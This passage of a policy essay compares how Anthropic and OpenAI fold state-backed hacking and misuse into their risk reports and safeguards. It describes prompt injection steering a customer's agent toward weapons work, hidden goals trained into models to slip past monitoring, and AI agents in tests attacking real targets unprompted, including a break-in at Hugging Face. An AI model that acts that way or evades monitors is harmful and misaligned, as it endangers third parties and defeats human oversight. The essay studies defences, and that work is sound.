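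Anthropic counts threat intelligence among its ASL-3 protections, alongside red-teaming (testers imitating attackers) and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. In October 2024, it had described a similar plan to regularly update its classifiers using data from monitoring and incident response.

Anthropic's policy also requires regular Risk Reports, in which the company must specify the threats it assessed, describe its safeguards and their effectiveness, and explain noteworthy changes since the previous report. Each report must cover at least the threats in the policy's table, which does not include hacking. A case of biological misuse can therefore change a required risk rating, but espionage has no required rating of its own.

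All these clauses leave the company to judge whether a case matters, and none requires it to reconsider a safeguard solely because a government was involved.

### State attackers in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The report has four ratings because Anthropic rates known and novel weapons separately. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by a security blogger on rud.is, points out that hacking has no chapter or rating, yet calls it "the single heaviest driver of change in the whole document".

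The Risk Report's appendix on protecting model weights does cover state attackers. According to rud.is, Anthropic still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope there, along with nation-state attackers who can combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic removed its list of excluded attackers from the policy in February, so the Risk Report now lists exclusions that the policy no longer does. The report also says that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop such attackers.

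Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and it expects models to improve faster than defences. It also argues that identity checks and defences against distillation make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive, since a model's abilities become harder to get through the product. If so, Anthropic's response to the distillation cases in its threat reports could increase the risk of theft by the attackers it says it cannot stop.

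Some of the report's other arguments depend on what an attacker wants. Anthropic exempts certain customers from its biological classifiers. An attacker could hide instructions in material that such a customer's AI agent reads (prompt injection) and make the agent work on a biological weapon. Anthropic considers this extremely unlikely to help anyone much. According to rud.is, the report's most interesting argument is that if a reliable method existed, criminals would already be using it to get free computing, and no significant operation of that kind is known to have succeeded. This is reasonable evidence about attackers who want money, but weaker evidence about a government, which could develop a method for one purpose and keep it secret.

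The LessWrong post describes a similar argument about people deliberately training hidden goals into a model. Anthropic considers the risk low because its monitoring would be hard to evade and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. The post calls this argument unsatisfying. A government might have a narrower aim, such as planting a weakness in a model that a rival's ministries use. The government would have a clear motive, although the resulting espionage might not count as a catastrophe.

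In another report from February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That report covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excludes threats involving intentional harm by people, so state misuse was outside its scope. Evidence from misuse cases fits better in Anthropic's general Risk Report from the same month, which includes a section on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are and how Anthropic fixes them.

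### Incidents that changed a risk rating

Two incidents affected Anthropic's ratings in August, and neither involved a government attacker. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which had internet access and no normal safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets without human direction. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, according to rud.is. Mainly because of these results, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It did this as a precaution, though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low".

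The other incident was a gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors' screening processes could not have stopped even what Anthropic calls "CB-1 threat actors". The label appears to refer to the attackers in Anthropic's lower weapons threat, who have only basic technical training. A state could have placed someone among these contractors more easily than among Anthropic's own staff.

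The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the logging of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic lost a source of leads for its investigators as well as a safeguard. The company later used another model to search the stored conversations, and found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from red-teaming. It also argued that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated use. Even so, it raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

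These revisions are evidence that Anthropic uses incidents to reassess risk, even when the details are embarrassing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports, but that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. However, both incidents concerned threats that Anthropic already rated, and a repeat of GTG-1002 would not fit an existing rating as easily.

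### From threat cases to safeguards

The study of 832 banned accounts led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and expanded its probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The company is also developing ways to recognise orchestration, such as an AI agent carrying out many steps alone or deciding where to go next in a network. GTG-1002, a state-linked case, was the study's main example of orchestration and so influenced what Anthropic now looks for.

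Anthropic also introduced safeguards that immediately block prohibited hacking requests to its most capable models, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme if they need help with tasks that both attackers and defenders perform.

The stated reason for the changes was how high-risk users behaved, regardless of who employed them. This is sensible, because a detector for autonomous attacks should work against criminals as well as state attackers. However, Guru and colleagues give no figures for how well the new detectors work. Anthropic could replay GTG-1002's recorded sessions through them and publish how soon they would have raised an alarm.

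By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal study of how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. In the August Risk Report, it said it was moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Hacking campaigns and weapons projects can consist of many requests that look harmless individually, as GTG-1002's did. According to rud.is, Anthropic had also seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several only by examining many requests together. The change is a problem for customers who want nothing stored, and rud.is expects some heavily regulated ones to leave.

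Distillation is the most complete example of a threat finding reaching a Risk Report. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying Claude in February 2026. In August it defined a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a model noticeably better at high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology. The volume Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would far exceed the transcript threshold.

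Anthropic then measured its defences by training other models on real Claude transcripts. The defences, which summarise Claude's reasoning and paraphrase its comments between steps, clearly reduced how much these models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic also conceded that the defences were "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them. Anthropic could report on hacking by state groups in the same way, by describing the attack, how it tested its response and where the response might fail.

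### Restricted releases and slower training

The table separates the reasons that companies gave for three decisions from what a reader might reasonably infer about states.

| Decision | Reason the company gave | Inference about states |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's hacking ability; time to design safeguards before attackers could use it | Government hackers were probably among the attackers Anthropic had in mind |
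| OpenAI created Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in December 2025 | Rapid progress in hacking tests; defenders' need for better tools | Vetting should also keep out foreign intelligence services, unless they can pass as defenders |
| OpenAI slowed work on its strongest models, August 2026 | A break-in by its own AI agents; Astra's possible Critical rating | Governments would want such a model, whether they stole it or used it through an account |

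Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic wanted to understand the model's hacking abilities before "threat actors" could use them. They do not single out states. Anthropic later released Fable 5 to the public, which has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but more extensive blocking.

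In April 2026, despite access restrictions, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. According to rud.is, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. But an intelligence service could look for similar weak points among a developer's suppliers.

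OpenAI's main reason for its trusted access programme was how fast its models were improving. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that their scores in capture-the-flag hacking contests had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and that OpenAI would now plan as though every new model could reach its High threshold. The post came out about a month after Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 but mentions neither that case nor state attackers in general. OpenAI said it was hiring testers to attack all its defences as "a determined and well-resourced adversary" might. That description would fit a state, but the post gives no results from these tests.

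OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) mentions state-backed hacking as one of several signs that threats were growing. Under the plan, users get more capable or less restricted models only if they accept stricter vetting and monitoring. OpenAI also checks suspicious activity against trusted intelligence sources to identify attackers and compromised accounts. If it finds abuse, it can lower a user's limits, require a new login or withdraw access. Identifying an attacker could therefore directly affect who gets to use a model.

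In the same document, OpenAI argued against restricting such models to "a very small number of approved partners". It did not name Anthropic, but Project Glasswing was the obvious comparison. OpenAI reasoned that similar abilities would soon spread anyway, so as many trusted defenders as possible should have them first. The case for a narrow release is stronger if the developer's lead lasts long enough for a few partners to fix the most important software. A wider release depends more on vetting, which is especially weak against states that can supply convincing companies and staff.

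Country limits are a developer's most direct way to keep out particular governments. Anthropic does not serve some countries, and OpenAI plans to extend trusted access with "trusted democratic allies and partners". These choices imply a view about which governments are dangerous, although the frameworks name none. Country limits are also easy to get around, and the chikungunya researchers did so with their hidden platform.

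OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 had little to do with human attackers. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold. In its announcement, OpenAI gave the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as its reasons. It did not mention state misuse there or in the earlier announcement, where it first said it could not rule out the Critical rating.

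State misuse was still relevant, because intelligence agencies pay experts to do what a model at the Critical threshold could do. But it is unclear from the announcements whether OpenAI considered how well its new controls would resist a government.

### Making the two documents consistent

Developers could make the documents easier to compare by specifying an attacker for each claim about a safeguard, without having to name a country. Testers can imitate "ten specialists with $1 million and six months" but not "malicious actors." Google already grades its protection of weights in a similar way, and Anthropic applies the idea to the screening of people with access in its remark about "CB-1 threat actors."

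OpenAI has proposed part of this for the whole industry. In December 2025 it said it was working with other developers, through the Frontier Model Forum, on a shared understanding of how different attackers might use AI and what limits each of them. In April it said it also wanted to agree on a threat model with governments. If developers used the same descriptions of attackers, readers could also compare companies' safeguards.

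A company could also report how its safeguards perform against state-level users, even if it does not promise to stop them. Anthropic does this for stolen weights in its August appendix, where it says it cannot stop the most capable states. The equivalent for the product would be to publish the result of a timed attack on the safeguards by a well-funded team.

An average success rate for all users would hide how much of the risk comes from state attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 990 casual attackers each have a 0.1% chance of getting dangerous help, while ten state-backed teams each have a 20% chance. On average, about one casual attacker and two state teams would succeed. The overall success rate would be only about 0.3%, but state teams would account for about two thirds of the expected successes.

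In their threat reports, companies could briefly note whether each case fell within their framework and what changed as a result. Anthropic says in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) that it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards. For GTG-1002, it could note more specifically that the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, that Claude's training to refuse harmful requests failed, and that Anthropic later changed its classifiers. For the chikungunya research, it could note that the classifiers blocked the original requests but that the user had more expertise than is assumed in the lower weapons threshold.

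Risk Reports could then refer to the relevant cases. In its June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) argued that developers should publish a safety framework, a system card for each new model the proposal covers, and a risk report at least every six months. A regulator that received all three could ask how the developer had taken its threat reports into account.

### Secrecy, cost and help for attackers

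Companies have good reason to keep some of this information private, since a public list of weak points would help attackers. Anthropic allows itself to remove exploitable material from its Risk Reports. It withheld specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring from the August report and removed its caveats about six of ten security measures, without saying which six. Readers may need those caveats to judge how well the weights would be protected against a state attacker.

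Outside reviewers can reduce the problem because they can examine details that the public cannot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence in the February Risk Report, but found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. A reviewer could assess resistance to state attackers in the same way and publish only a conclusion. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time.

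Cost is a more serious obstacle to realistic tests. Few developers would pay to imitate an operation at level 4 of RAND's attacker scale before each release. Monitoring is expensive too. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models.

A smaller test could still be useful, though more for revealing a weakness than for supporting a claim of safety. If ten specialists defeat a safeguard within a month, a larger state team with comparable skills probably could too. The company would learn much less about what a state could do if the specialists failed, and it should say so.

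Publishing the result could also help attackers plan, because a government that reads that a safeguard lasted six weeks knows roughly how much effort to expect. The company could wait until it has fixed the weakness and then give a broad range, such as "weeks" or "months". Some governments would find out anyway by experimenting through ordinary accounts, but publication might encourage others to try.

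The notes in threat reports would raise fewer of these difficulties. They would take little effort to write, and most of the information about the attack would already be public. An operator might misread "outside the framework" as permission, so the company should add that its usage policy still prohibits the activity. Embarrassment is a harder problem, because a series of these notes could show how often serious misuse falls outside a company's main safety policy.
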